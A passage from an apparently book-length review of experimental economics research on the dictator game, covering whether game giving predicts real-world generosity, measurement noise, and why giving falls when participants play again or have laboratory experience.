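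A correlation of this size doesn't help much in predicting what one person will do. Guessing that all 102 people will return the letter is right 67 times, and so is guessing that only those who gave in the game will return it, because half of the people who gave nothing also returned the letter. The averages were similar, with 73% giving something in the game and 66% returning the letter, but about a third of the participants were generous in one situation and not in the other, which doesn't show up in a comparison of averages like Stoop's.

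### Five requests outside a London laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, worried that researchers who test one game against one behavior are more likely to publish the result if they find a link. They recruited 363 people at the London School of Economics and had them play several games, including a £10 dictator game. On another day, as each person left the laboratory with £30 in cash, an assistant made one of five requests.

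| Request | People | Agreed | Correlation with dictator transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% | 0.04 |
| Lend a phone for a short call | 44 | 70% | 0.06 |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% | −0.25 |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% | 0.20 |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% | −0.05 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level. Across all the games and requests, only one of 48 correlations is significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance alone.

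Each row comes from a small group. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.2 would reach significance less than a third of the time, so no single row can rule out a link like the one Franzen and Pointner found. Across the three requests for money, which together cover about 180 people, the correlation is −0.06. A true correlation much above 0.09 would be hard to reconcile with this, although combining different causes may hide a link with giving to one of them.

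The requests also differed from the game in that an assistant asked each person face to face. Someone who keeps all the money when deciding in private may still give a pound to avoid an awkward refusal, as many people do with door-to-door fundraisers.

The published article, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), adds a meta-analysis of earlier work on several games. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) report in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* that the average correlation between game and field behavior was 0.14, and that 39.7% of the correlations were significant. If researchers tend to leave weak results unpublished, the true average is probably lower.

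Studies of the dictator game outside universities are similarly mixed. Barr and Zeitlin found that giving among 487 Ugandan schoolteachers correlated weakly and positively with the time they spent teaching. Carpenter and Myers found that volunteer firefighters in Vermont gave more than their neighbors, but how much a firefighter gave did not predict how often they responded to calls. Gurven and Winking's *Collective Action in Action* studied the Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia, and found no robust correlation between giving in games and everyday behavior such as sharing food or contributing to a feast.

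Experimenters have not agreed on what the dictator game should predict, so a defender could reply that nobody designed it to predict how people share meat or carry boxes. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed articles in leading economics journals and noted every real-world setting that researchers linked to such games. Of the 18 dictator-game papers that named a setting, 39% mentioned political and social issues, 33% social and household interactions, and only 28% charity. The examples included a man who distorts his beliefs to justify cheating on his wife. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla point out that, without an agreed target, researchers can dismiss a failed prediction as irrelevant and explain a successful one with an analogy they thought of afterwards.

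### Comparisons with surveys

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also gave their participants a questionnaire about past behavior, with 20 items such as giving directions to a stranger, donating blood or giving money to charity. Dictator transfers correlated at 0.20 with the total score. The correlation was only 0.04 for the three items about money, which one might expect to be closest to the game.

Surveys predict behavior in the game better when their questions resemble it. Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) gave university students in Tehran the Preference Survey Module, a set of questions that economists chose because the answers predicted behavior in paid games. Questions that described a hypothetical version of a game predicted how students played the real one. Among the more general questions, only those about altruism produced results close to the original ones. But a hypothetical dictator game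 is so similar to a paid one that a correlation between them is weak evidence that either measures generosity elsewhere.

The game's procedure can also affect these comparisons. Walkowitz compared several versions of the dictator game with people's personal values, donations and social value orientation, a measure of how they weigh their own gains against another person's. Paying only some of the participants distorted the expected links, as did having people decide without knowing whether they would be the dictator. Uncertainty about the roles also made people more generous, whereas Grech and colleagues had estimated lower giving when a draw determined the roles.

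### Noise in a single choice

Some of these correlations may be low because one decision is a poor measure of how a person usually behaves. A usually generous student may keep the $10 because she has just paid a parking fine, or ignore a fundraiser because she is late for class. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people. Researchers can estimate the dictator game's reliability by having people play twice and correlating their first and second decisions.

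Random variation on either side lowers the correlation that a researcher observes:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the outside act)

Suppose the true correlation between people's usual generosity in the game and outside it is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.5 for one play of the game and 0.3 for one act outside it. The observed correlation would then be about 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.3) = 0.19. Even a true correlation of 1 would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.39.

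Averaging several observations raises reliability, because random variation partly cancels out. The average of *k* observations, each with reliability *r*, has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In the example, averaging over seven plays of the game and fourteen outside acts raises the reliabilities to 0.88 and 0.86, and the observed correlation to 0.43.

In Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, participants reconstructed their day for 14 days, including any helpful acts, and played three games on seven occasions. The correlation between a single act and a single play was low, but the games predicted behavior much better when the researchers averaged over more acts and more plays. Participants reported their own acts, so those who like to think of themselves as generous may have remembered more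 of them.

Benz and Meier's measure of giving outside the game is less noisy, since a student's donations in different semesters had a correlation of around 0.8. Their classroom measure was still a single decision. If its reliability was 0.5, the observed correlations of 0.28 and 0.40 between classroom and outside giving correspond to true correlations of roughly 0.4 and 0.6.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the London results. With the reliabilities in the example, a true correlation of 0.5 would produce an observed correlation of about 0.19, but Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found −0.06 for the three requests for money. Either their measurements were much noisier than in the example, or people had different motives for giving in the game and giving when asked for money.

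### Making the game more like the donation

*Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* examines which differences between the game and a real donation matter. Students in Barcelona played one or two versions of the game with about €5. When they returned a few days later for unrelated tasks, they received €15 in cash and walked out through a square where a woman was collecting for a medical charity. The researchers recorded how much each student gave.

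In the standard game with another student, transfers had a correlation of 0.21 with the donations in the square, among 102 people. With a similar charity as the recipient, the correlation was about 0.18. It was about 0.58 among 101 people who first earned the €5 by typing sequences of characters. In the last version, 98 people also earned their money, a woman with a bucket asked them for a donation at the laboratory door, and the correlation was 0.65.

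Whether people were giving their own money made the largest difference. People who later gave nothing in the square had given the charity an average of €1.96 when the experimenter supplied the €5, consistent with the earlier finding that dictators share unearned money more freely. Playing a game beforehand did not noticeably change donations in the square, where control groups who had done other tasks gave about as much.

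A correlation of 0.65 is high for two separate acts, but the last version of the game hardly differs from the donation it predicts. People who give when a woman with a bucket asks them at one door tend to give when another woman asks them outside, which may reflect altruism or a dislike of saying no. A few weeks later, the researchers emailed the students a link to volunteering opportunities and recorded who looked at them. Making the game more like the donation did not make it better at predicting who looked.

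## People who play the game again

Wang and Navarro-Martinez improved their predictions by averaging over seven plays of each game. Averaging helps like this only if every play measures the same thing, apart from random variation. But when researchers invite the same dictators back, the average transfer usually falls. It fell by nearly half over seven months in a Spanish study, and dictators in a German study left recipients almost nothing by the third round of sessions.

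### Granada in October and May

In *Second-to-Fourth Digit Ratio Has a Non-Monotonic Impact on Altruism*, Brañas-Garza, Kovářík and Neyse (2013) mainly studied whether exposure to sex hormones before birth affects generosity. They used the length of the index finger relative to the ring finger as a sign of that exposure. Students with intermediate ratios gave the most. Brañas-Garza also worked on the later experiments with £1 and £5.

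The team visited all four first-year economics classes at the University of Granada in the first week of October 2010, before the students knew one another, and again in May 2011. Each time, the students listed their friends in the class and then decided how to split €5 with another participant picked at random. Everyone made the dictator's decision, and each had a one-in-two chance of being given that role.

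The students gave €1.62 on average in October (32.4% of the endowment) and €0.89 in May (17.8%). The median transfer fell from €2 to €1. Espinosa and Kovářík (2015) reanalyzed the data in *Prosocial behavior and gender* and reported that over 91% of the students did not raise their giving.

Men cut their gifts by €0.79 and women by €0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Espinosa and Kovářík find a significant difference when they leave out the students who gave more the second time. But selecting people by how their giving changed is a poor way to compare those changes, so this is only weak evidence that men adjust more than women.

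By the end of the seven months, these students had also taken a year of economics courses, and the researchers had invited them to a paid session on risk in April. The study therefore mixes the effect of having played the game with the effects of economics training and a little laboratory experience. The students had also got to know their classmates, but that should have raised giving if it had any effect, because dictators gave more to friends than to strangers in another experiment that Espinosa and Kovářík reanalyzed.

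### The nineteen newcomers

Nineteen students came to the May session without having played in October. Brañas-Garza and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because they were not comparable with the students who had played before. These newcomers gave €1.59 more, on average, than the other students in May. If the others gave €0.89, the newcomers gave about €2.48, almost half the endowment.

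The newcomers' large gifts suggest that having played before lowered giving among the others. The newcomers had presumably attended the same lectures over the same seven months, so they too should have given little if the economics courses or the approach of exams had made students less giving.

The main weakness of this comparison is that nobody assigned the nineteen newcomers to skip the October session. Some may have enrolled late, and others may have left the room in October because they didn't want to take part. Students like these could differ from their classmates in ways that also affect how much they give. Chance is a smaller concern. If the newcomers' gifts varied about as much as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of roughly €1, the true difference probably lies between €1.10 and €2.10.

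The newcomers gave €0.86 more than the October students, who were also playing for the first time. Perhaps the newcomers were unusually generous, which would make them a poor guide to what the returning students would have given if they had never played. Or perhaps first-time players give more in May because they know their classmates by then. In that case, the effect of having played would be larger than the drop from October to May, and closer to the full €1.59.

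The comparison was also unplanned. The researchers mention it to explain why they excluded the newcomers, and a large difference justifies excluding people better than a small one. If the two groups had given similar amounts, the newcomers might have stayed in the main sample without their results being reported separately.

Researchers could run a planned version by randomly choosing half of the October volunteers to play, then inviting all the volunteers to play in May. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of €0.71, they would need only about 30 first-time players and 30 returning players in May.

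### Three waves in Magdeburg

Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017), in *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, tried to remove some of these complications. They recruited students from many fields at the University of Magdeburg, used a double-blind procedure, and gave the dictators no feedback about anyone else's choices. Of the 40 students who played as dictators, 35 completed all three waves, which were four weeks apart. The researchers found new recipients for every session and told the dictators so.

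Each wave had two sessions within a week. In the first session, dictators played four "take" games. Both players started with 500 cents in a laboratory currency, worth €3.33, and the dictator could take any part of the recipient's money in steps of 50 cents. For every 50 cents the recipient lost, the dictator gained 100, 75, 50 or 25 cents, depending on the game. In the second session, dictators played four "give" games. Both players again started with 500 cents, but the dictator could only give money, and the recipient gained between 25 and 100 cents for every 50 cents given.

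| Average per game, in laboratory cents | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the recipient, out of 500 | 301.8 | 425.4 | 496.4 |
| Left for the recipient | 198.2 | 74.6 | 3.6 |
| Received by the recipient in the give games | 8.57 | 5.71 | 5.71 |

Dictators left recipients with about 40% of their money in wave 1, 15% in wave 2 and less than 1% in wave 3. Of the 35 dictators, 28 never took less in any game than they had in an earlier wave. In wave 1, dictators tended to take less when the recipient lost more for each cent the dictator gained, as people who care about the recipient would. By wave 3, the recipient's loss per cent gained made no significant difference to how much dictators took.

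We can learn almost nothing about change from the give games, because giving was close to zero from the start. Of the 35 dictators, 23 gave nothing in any give game in any wave. Both players began with equal amounts, so any gift would have left the dictator poorer than the recipient. Someone like Lena, who dislikes unequal payoffs, would never choose that. This can't be the whole explanation, since most of Cox's dictators accepted ending up with less than the recipient when the experimenter tripled their gift. The Magdeburg dictators may have been less generous than Cox's. They had also always played the take games a few days earlier, which may have affected how they saw the give games.

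The researchers added two games in which another participant moved first and either cooperated or did not. In one of these games, if the other person had cooperated, the dictator could either leave both players with 500 cents or take 700 and leave the other person 100. Depending on the situation, 54% to 63% of dictators made the selfish choice in every wave, 20% to 29% went from cooperative to selfish, and only 3% to 9% went from selfish to cooperative.

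Before wave 3, dictators learned about the games one at a time and did not know how many there would be. In wave 3, they learned about all five at the beginning of each session. Brosig-Koch and colleagues argue that this should have made it easier to be generous, since a dictator who wanted to help someone could choose the game in which helping was cheapest. That is reasonable but untested, and a participant who sees five similar games together might just as easily treat them as a puzzle about earning money. The rise from 301.8 to 425.4 cents, which came before the change, is therefore better evidence of the effect of playing again than the rise from 425.4 to 496.4.

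A more serious gap is that, although the researchers replaced the recipients every time, they describe no group of students who played as dictators for the first time in wave 2 or 3. If students in Magdeburg run short of money as the term goes on, first-time dictators in wave 3 would also have taken more than those in wave 1, and we would mistake the effect of having less money for the effect of experience.

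Brosig-Koch and colleagues reply that whatever happened to the students between the waves would have pushed some toward generosity and others toward selfishness, and so shown up as noise. This is a good answer for private events, such as a parking fine or a good exam result, but not for events that affect all students at once, such as the end of term. Still, it is hard to think of a seasonal influence strong enough to reduce the share dictators leave recipients from 40% to 1% in eight weeks.

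"Wave 3" also involves much more than a third play. By the time it began, each dictator had already played sixteen modified dictator games.

### Two visits in Miami

*Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 221 University of Miami students and 55 other residents of the area. They played six rounds of the dictator game, with 50 cents or $1 at stake in each, and then a trust game, in which one player decides how much of an endowment to send to a partner, the experimenters triple the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Finally, they watched videos from three charities and could donate some of their earnings. Two hundred of them came back at least a week later and made all of these decisions again.

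| Average share of the available money | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Given in the dictator game | 36% | 29% |
| Sent to the partner in the trust game | 50% | 49% |
| Returned to the partner in the trust game | 42% | 36% |
| Donated to charity | 54% | 38% |

The first column has data from about 270 people and the second from about 195, so part of each drop could come from which people came back. But the researchers report in a companion article that giving, returning and donating all fell on the second visit, while sending did not.

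Unlike the other three decisions, sending money in the trust game can earn the player a profit. A player who sends 50 cents gives the partner $1.50. If the partner returns 36% of that, the sender gets back 54 cents, a gain of 4 cents. A selfish person who expects this will keep sending money. On their second visit, participants cut back only on the decisions that could not benefit them, so they had not simply become meaner or more careless.

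The fall in donations is harder to interpret than the fall in dictator giving. Participants filled in questionnaires about their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness just before the charity videos on the first visit, but not on the second. Someone who has just reported how often they volunteer may feel awkward about refusing a charity. The questionnaires came after the dictator game, so they can't explain why people gave more in that game on the first visit.

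Dictator giving fell by 7 points in Miami and by almost 15 in Granada. The stakes, the participants and the time between plays all differed, and only the Granada participants had taken a year of economics together. An experiment comparing separate groups of first-time and returning players would need about 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference, compared with about 30 in each group for a fall like Granada's.

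### Many rounds in one sitting, and results that don't fit

Brosig-Koch and colleagues also review experiments with several rounds in one session, the kind of repetition that lowered giving in Engel's regression. They report less uniform results from these experiments than from their own.

Achtziger, Alós-Ferrer and Wagner had people play twelve dictator games in a row, and giving declined. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber also found a decline over twelve rounds. About a year later they ran a similar series with different people and found no decline, but the new group started out giving about as much as the earlier group had at the end. They don't explain the difference. The later group may have included more people with experience of such games, or the two groups may have differed in some other way.

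Brañas-Garza, Bucheli, Espinosa and García-Muñoz had each participant play sixteen dictator games that differed in what the players knew about each other. The number of games a person had already played made no difference to giving. The description of the recipient changed with each game, so people may have had less chance to settle into a routine.

Cason and Mui had dictators decide twice. In between, some learned what another participant had chosen and others learned another participant's birthday. Those who learned a birthday became more selfish on average, while those who learned about a choice did not. Knowing what someone else chose may give people a standard to keep to. Dictators who play repeatedly without feedback, as in Magdeburg, have no such standard.

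Repeated play has less effect on average behavior in public goods games, in which several people pay into a common fund that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok also ran separate waves and found that average cooperation stayed quite stable. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam found similar results in rural Vietnam. In these games a player's income depends on what others do, so someone may keep contributing because they expect others to. As with the senders in Miami, a selfish calculation doesn't always lead people to give less.

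Researchers can also compare participants in a new experiment by whether they have taken part in earlier ones. In *On the independence of history*, Matthey and Regner (2013) analyzed experiments in which participants allocated money, as in the dictator and ultimatum games. People who had taken part in earlier experiments tended to keep more for themselves. Matthey and Regner conclude that researchers can't assume that one experiment has no effect on the next when people participate repeatedly. Unlike studies that follow the same people over time, this comparison may partly reflect who signs up again, if people who come for the money attend more sessions and also keep more in each. Other researchers have found no effect of general laboratory experience.

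### Do the same people remain the generous ones?

In Granada, the correlation between students' gifts in October and May was weak, at 0.327. It would have been 1 if every student had cut their gift by exactly half. A straight-line fit to the Granada figures predicts that a student who gave €2.50 in October would give about €1.17 in May, and one who gave nothing would give about €0.37. The gap between them shrinks from €2.50 to €0.80, and individual students varied widely around these predictions.

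In Miami the correlations between visits ranged from 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the decision. Part of this higher stability arises because McAuliffe and colleagues averaged six rounds per visit, which removes some of the random variation in a single choice. The visits could also be as little as a week apart, whereas over seven months some people will have changed and others will have forgotten what they gave.

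These numbers can serve as estimates of the game's reliability. If one play has a reliability of 0.33, the average of seven plays has a reliability of 0.77. But this calculation assumes that people don't change between plays, except at random. If some people learn to be selfish quickly and others slowly, their seven-play average partly measures how fast they learn.

In Magdeburg, dictators made stable choices mainly if they were selfish from the start. Brosig-Koch and colleagues found that the vast majority of those who began with generous choices later made more selfish ones. By wave 3, every dictator was taking an average of at least 450 of the 500 cents, so they could hardly be ranked by generosity. When everyone chooses nearly the same amount, the game can't predict who will be generous elsewhere, even if each person's choices are reliable.

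### Why the later gifts are smaller

Brosig-Koch and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in giving, fading demand effects and moral licensing. McAuliffe and colleagues favor a third, that people learn that nothing happens to them if they are selfish, and connect it to a fourth, that people lose a habit they brought from everyday life. All four predict that average giving will fall, so observing a fall doesn't help us choose between them.

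**Fading demand effects.** People new to a laboratory don't know what the study is about or how they are supposed to behave, so they look for cues. Brosig-Koch and colleagues suggest that the standard game gives them an obvious one, and that many conclude the researchers are testing their altruism. After a few sessions they know the routine, and the cue affects them less. The double-blind procedure in Magdeburg, like Hoffman's envelopes, could hide the dictators' choices but could not remove the cue.

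An earlier experiment by Brañas-Garza makes this plausible. He added a sentence to the instructions reminding dictators that the recipient depended on them, and gifts rose. The increase was larger when a professor ran the session than when a research assistant did, which is easier to explain if participants were responding to the person in charge. But Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues changed the wording of the dictator game in a large experiment and found no effect, so such cues don't always matter.

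Researchers could test whether giving falls because demand effects fade by asking players at each visit what they think the experimenters hope to see. If so, the people whose guesses change most should also cut their giving most. Researchers could also tell half of the returning players that the study is about generosity, which would restore the cue without creating any rewards or penalties. If giving recovered, that would point to demand effects, because people who had merely learned that selfishness has no consequences would have no reason to change.

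People sometimes feel free to act selfishly after acting well, an effect called moral licensing. In the series of sixteen games, dictators who gave money in one game tended to give less in the next, and those who had been selfish tended to give more. Some of this alternation would occur without moral licensing, because an unusually large gift is usually followed by a smaller one through random variation alone.

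Licensing is a poor explanation for the later waves in Magdeburg. Dictators in wave 2 took 85% of the recipients' money, so most of them had no recent good deed to draw on. By the same logic, they should have felt some pressure to make up for taking so much, but in wave 3 they took almost everything. In Granada, a licence from giving €1.62 in October would have had to last until May. At most, licensing may help explain why giving fell the first time.

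A test of the licensing explanation would have to separate the effect of having given from the effect of having played. On the first visit, the experimenters could let half of the dictators choose the split and have a computer choose it for the other half, with the procedure otherwise the same. Only people who had chosen to be generous could feel licensed, so only they should give less on the second visit than newcomers do. If the dictators whose split the computer chose also gave less, familiarity with the situation would be a better explanation.

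In his blog post *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?*, McAuliffe explains that participants could have learned on their first visit that nobody would thank them for being generous or get angry with them for being stingy. He and his colleagues had therefore predicted that people would share and donate less the second time. The amounts people sent in the trust game stayed steady, which supports this account because sending money in that game can still earn the sender money when nobody is watching.

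Someone who splits $1 evenly learns that nobody praises them for it, but they have to infer from how the session works what happens to people who keep the whole dollar. In some experiments, people can also learn by being recipients. Half of the students in Granada were recipients, so some of them may have been paid very little and concluded that others keep the money. This can't explain the result in Magdeburg, where the dictators never depended on another dictator's gift.

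If people have learned that selfishness is safe in the laboratory, they should become generous again when it isn't. Researchers could test this by letting recipients identify the dictators on the second visit and seeing whether returning players give as much as newcomers in the same situation. Researchers should also be able to teach people this lesson before they first play. Franzen and Pointner's random devices, which lowered giving, may have done this by making it obvious that nobody could trace a choice.

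This explanation overlaps with fading demand effects, since Brosig-Koch and colleagues also expect players to discover that no rewards or sanctions follow. But in the demand-effects explanation, players initially wanted to meet the researchers' expectations, while in this one they were protecting themselves against disapproval or retaliation.

Rand and his colleagues developed the social heuristics hypothesis, according to which people learn in everyday life that cooperation usually benefits them, because others can reward those who cooperate and punish those who don't. Cooperation becomes a habit, so they cooperate automatically even in an anonymous experiment where it no longer benefits them. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* states that, under this hypothesis, people who have played many one-shot games have had a chance to adjust, so their first impulse should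 no longer favor cooperation.

The main evidence comes from experiments that hurry people. Rand, Greene and Nowak asked participants in a public goods game to decide either within ten seconds or only after ten seconds, and those who had to hurry contributed more. However, many participants ignored the time limits. When Espinosa and Kovářík included everyone, hurried participants contributed about as much as people without a time limit. People who had to wait contributed somewhat less than people without a limit, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The public goods game also differs from the dictator game because a player may contribute in the expectation that others will.

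*Rethinking spontaneous giving* raises a theoretical objection. To apply an everyday habit to an unfamiliar game, a person must first notice that the game resembles everyday situations, which may take some effort. The first impulse may then be selfish, and the cooperative response may come a little later. People may also cooperate out of a general principle, such as treating others as they would like to be treated, which need not come from habit.

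The drop in giving in Granada is also hard to explain as a weakened cooperative habit, because it came after a gap of seven months. The students spent those months in ordinary life, with friends, shops and shared flats, where the habit supposedly forms, so they should have regained whatever a single game had weakened. Yet giving fell by more in Granada than in Miami, where people could return after a week. A defender could answer that people keep separate habits for separate places and that the October session taught the students one for experiments, though it would be surprising if one short session were enough.

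Making both newcomers and returning players decide quickly would help test this hypothesis. If it is right, newcomers should give more when hurried. McAuliffe leaves open two possibilities for returning players. They may have acquired a selfish habit, in which case they should give little even in a hurry. Or they may still have the old generous impulse and override it by thinking, in which case a time limit should bring back some of their generosity.

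More than one of these explanations could be right, and Brosig-Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't determine how much each contributes. Moral licensing seems the weakest of the four as an explanation for a lasting decline. The trust game results favor an explanation based on what people gain or lose by being generous, which fits both the learning and the habit accounts. The results fit demand effects less well, since a participant who stops trying to look generous might also stop sending money to a partner.

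### The first play or the third?

Brosig-Koch and colleagues think later play may be the better guide to behavior outside the laboratory. Like List, they point out that gifts of cash to anonymous strangers are rare in everyday life. If demand effects inflate the first transfer, researchers could measure everyday behavior more accurately by repeating their sessions or recruiting people already familiar with the game.

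McAuliffe and colleagues advise anyone who wants to measure a general tendency to cooperate to recruit people without experience of economic games, such as residents who have had little contact with psychological research. Experienced participants are suitable for studying how people behave once they are used to anonymity.

Their advice relies on comparing people's choices in the games with how they described themselves and how friends and relatives described them. The researchers combined each person's choices in the dictator and trust games into a single cooperativeness score. The table shows how this score correlated with these descriptions.

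| Trait | Who reported it | Score from first visit | Score from second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | The participant | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Altruism | Friends and relatives | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Trust | The participant | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Trust | Friends and relatives | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness | The participant | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trustworthiness | Friends and relatives | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Most correlations were lower on the second visit, and the one for self-reported trust fell to zero. But the evidence of a decline is much weaker for altruism, which the dictator game is supposed to measure. The correlation with friends' and relatives' reports of altruism fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. It was statistically significant only on the first visit, partly because fewer people came to the second. For the dictator game alone, McAuliffe and colleagues found a correlation with reported altruism of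 only about 0.03 or 0.04, even on the first visit. These results are a reason to prefer first-time players when measuring trust, but hardly one when measuring altruism.

The two sides also draw on different kinds of evidence. Brosig-Koch and colleagues focus on average giving, and McAuliffe and colleagues on ranking people. A third play could improve the measure of average giving and still be useless for ranking people, as it would have been in Magdeburg.

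A gift from someone playing for the third time is better evidence of altruism than a gift from a newcomer. Someone who still gives $3 after two anonymous sessions, knowing that nobody will react, is less likely to be guessing at the experimenter's wishes, worrying about disapproval or following a habit. In Miami, people still gave 29% on their second visit, so giving doesn't always collapse with repetition as it did in Magdeburg.

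Keeping everything on the third play, however, is weak evidence that a person lacks altruism. They may have concluded that people come to the laboratory to earn money and nobody minds, much as a kind person will bluff a friend at poker. The participants in Magdeburg took a stranger's €3.33 after sixteen similar games, but they might still help a stranger in need outside the laboratory.

Averaging seven plays by the same person gives a more precise measure than using one, but the player is new to the game only in the first. Researchers could avoid some of this problem by having each person make decisions with different recipients and prices of giving in one session, as Andreoni and Miller did, although participants may also learn during a session.

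A researcher interested only in first-time players still needs to know who has played before. Suppose newcomers give 32.4% and returning players give 17.8%, as in Granada. If 10% of one group and 40% of another have played before, the first group will give about 31% on average and the second about 27%. This difference of over 4 points is larger than the 2.3-point gap between women and men in giving to another person, and it would appear even if the two groups had been equally generous when they were new to the game.

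## Participants with long laboratory experience

The dictators in Granada, Magdeburg and Miami had all played the game by their second visit. Many volunteers on a university's list are more like Owen, the history student who has attended thirty paid sessions but never divided money with a stranger. Owen should give little the first time he plays if giving falls because people get used to laboratories, but about as much as a newcomer if it falls because they get used to this particular game.

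### Thirty-one experiments or three

*Does Experience Affect Fairness and Reciprocity in Lab Experiments?* (Medda, Pelligra and Reggiani, 2016) used recruitment records at the University of Cologne to compare 67 people who had taken part in at least 15 experiments with 67 who had taken part in one to five. The experienced group had attended 31 on average and the less experienced group three. One person in the experienced group had attended 86. The two groups were similar in age and sex, and roughly similar shares had taken a class in game theory (34% and 27%).

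All 134 people first acted as dictators, dividing 100 points worth €16.67 under a double-blind procedure. They then played an ultimatum game, a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people choose whether to cooperate and each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does. Nobody learned any results until the end.

| Average decision | At least 15 experiments | One to five experiments |
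|---|---|---|
| Given in the dictator game, out of 100 | 27.5 | 31.1 |
| Offered in the ultimatum game, out of 100 | 39.6 | 37.9 |
| Smallest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| Sent to the partner in the trust game, out of 50 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Refused to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 63% |

Experienced participants gave 3.6 points less in the dictator game, but they offered, sent and cooperated slightly more in the other games, so they don't look more selfish in general. None of these differences is statistically significant.

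The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect on dictators. Transfers had a standard deviation of 22.6 points in the experienced group and 20.6 in the other, so the standard error of the difference is √(22.6²/67 + 20.6²/67), or about 3.7 points. The data are consistent with experienced people giving anywhere from 11 points less than the others to 4 points more. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 10.5 points. It would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as Granada's fall of nearly 15 points, but would have missed one as large as Miami's 7 points about half the time. Detecting a true difference of 3.6 points would take about 570 people in each group.

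The dictators also had little money at stake. The computer picked one round, one game and one role to pay for, so a dictator's first decision had a 1-in-24 chance of counting. A gift of 30 points (€5) cost about 21 cents on average, although participants didn't yet know how many decisions would follow.

A more basic limitation is that even the less experienced group had taken part in laboratory experiments before. Medda and colleagues excluded complete beginners. In 2016 they explained that an unfamiliar environment might stress beginners, and in 2021 that the laboratory had few of them on its list. If most of the change happens in the first one or two sessions, it had already happened in both groups.

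### Similar games and other experiments

Other evidence suggests that the kind of past experiment matters more than the number. According to Medda and colleagues, Matthey and Regner found that past participants kept more for themselves if they had taken part in experiments with similar games. Matthey and Regner concluded from questionnaires after the sessions that people learn from negative experiences, which presumably include receiving little from someone else.

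*Experience in public goods experiments*, by Conte, Levati and Montinari, distinguishes experience in similar experiments from experience in other kinds. Students who had already taken part in public goods games or similar experiments contributed less to the common fund and expected others to contribute less. A smaller share of them cooperated regardless of what others did, and a larger share were selfish. Experience in other kinds of experiments also affected contributions, but less.

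On this evidence, Owen's auctions and memory tests should matter less than a single earlier dictator game. That makes the Cologne result harder to explain, because someone who has attended 31 experiments has probably divided money more often than someone who has attended three. The less experienced people may already have played such a game, or the effect of experience may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

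### Telling dictators how experienced the recipient is

The Cologne participants then played all four games twice more, each time with a new partner. In one round the instructions described the partner as having about as much experience as the participant, and in the other as having a different level of experience. In the 2016 analysis, this information had no significant effect on dictators.

Medda and colleagues (2021) analyzed the two groups separately and found some small changes. Less experienced dictators gave about 4 points less to a recipient they knew was experienced, though this difference was only marginally significant. Experienced dictators did not change their giving significantly. In the ultimatum game, experienced people offered 2 to 4 points less after learning anything about the other player, and in the trust game they sent about 4 points less to an inexperienced partner.

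The rounds with information always came after the round without it, and no group played three rounds without information. Repetition alone could therefore have caused the drops. This seems likely for the ultimatum offers, which fell whether or not the other player was experienced. For the dictator game, there is hardly any evidence that the recipient's experience matters.

### First-time participants in other games

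In *Experienced vs. inexperienced participants in the lab*, Benndorf, Moellers and Normann (2017) recruited complete beginners and compared them with people who had extensive laboratory experience, but they did not include a dictator game. According to the experiment's instructions, participants played a trust game, an ultimatum game and two games of strategy, rolled a die in a task that tested whether they would lie for €10, and answered questions about risk.

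The second player's decision in the trust game comes closest to a dictator's. The first player could end the game with €5 each or hand control to the second player, who then chose between €7 each and €8.50 for themselves with €3.50 for the first player. As in the dictator game, the other player could not respond. Experienced people were less likely to choose the equal payment, but choosing the unequal one also meant betraying someone who had relied on them, which a dictator never does. Experienced people were also less willing to hand over control as first players, unlike the returning players in Miami, who sent about as much as before.

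Experienced participants and beginners did not differ in the ultimatum game, the strategy games or the die task. In one strategy game, two people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closer to two-thirds of their average won €10. With two players the lower number always wins, so a player who chooses 0 can't lose. Attending many experiments had therefore not taught the experienced participants to spot the best strategy. They did make fewer inconsistent choices than beginners in the questions about risk.

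These results don't tell us whether experienced dictators give less, since the similar ultimatum offers may only reflect a similar fear of refusal.

### Different norms for the laboratory

Experience may change what people consider acceptable in an experiment. Schmidt, Schwieren and Sproten (2019, *Norms in the Lab*) tested this at Heidelberg University with 73 first-time participants and 68 people who had attended at least ten experiments. They used Krupka and Weber's method, which pays people if their rating matches the most common one. Each session contained only first-time or only experienced participants, but they were not told this.

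Participants rated choices in five small dictator games that they imagined taking place in the laboratory. In one game, the dictator could keep €15 and leave the recipient €5, or give both players €9. On Krupka and Weber's scale from −1 to 1, the unequal option received an average rating of −0.19 from first-time participants and 0.18 from experienced ones. Of the five differences in ratings, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

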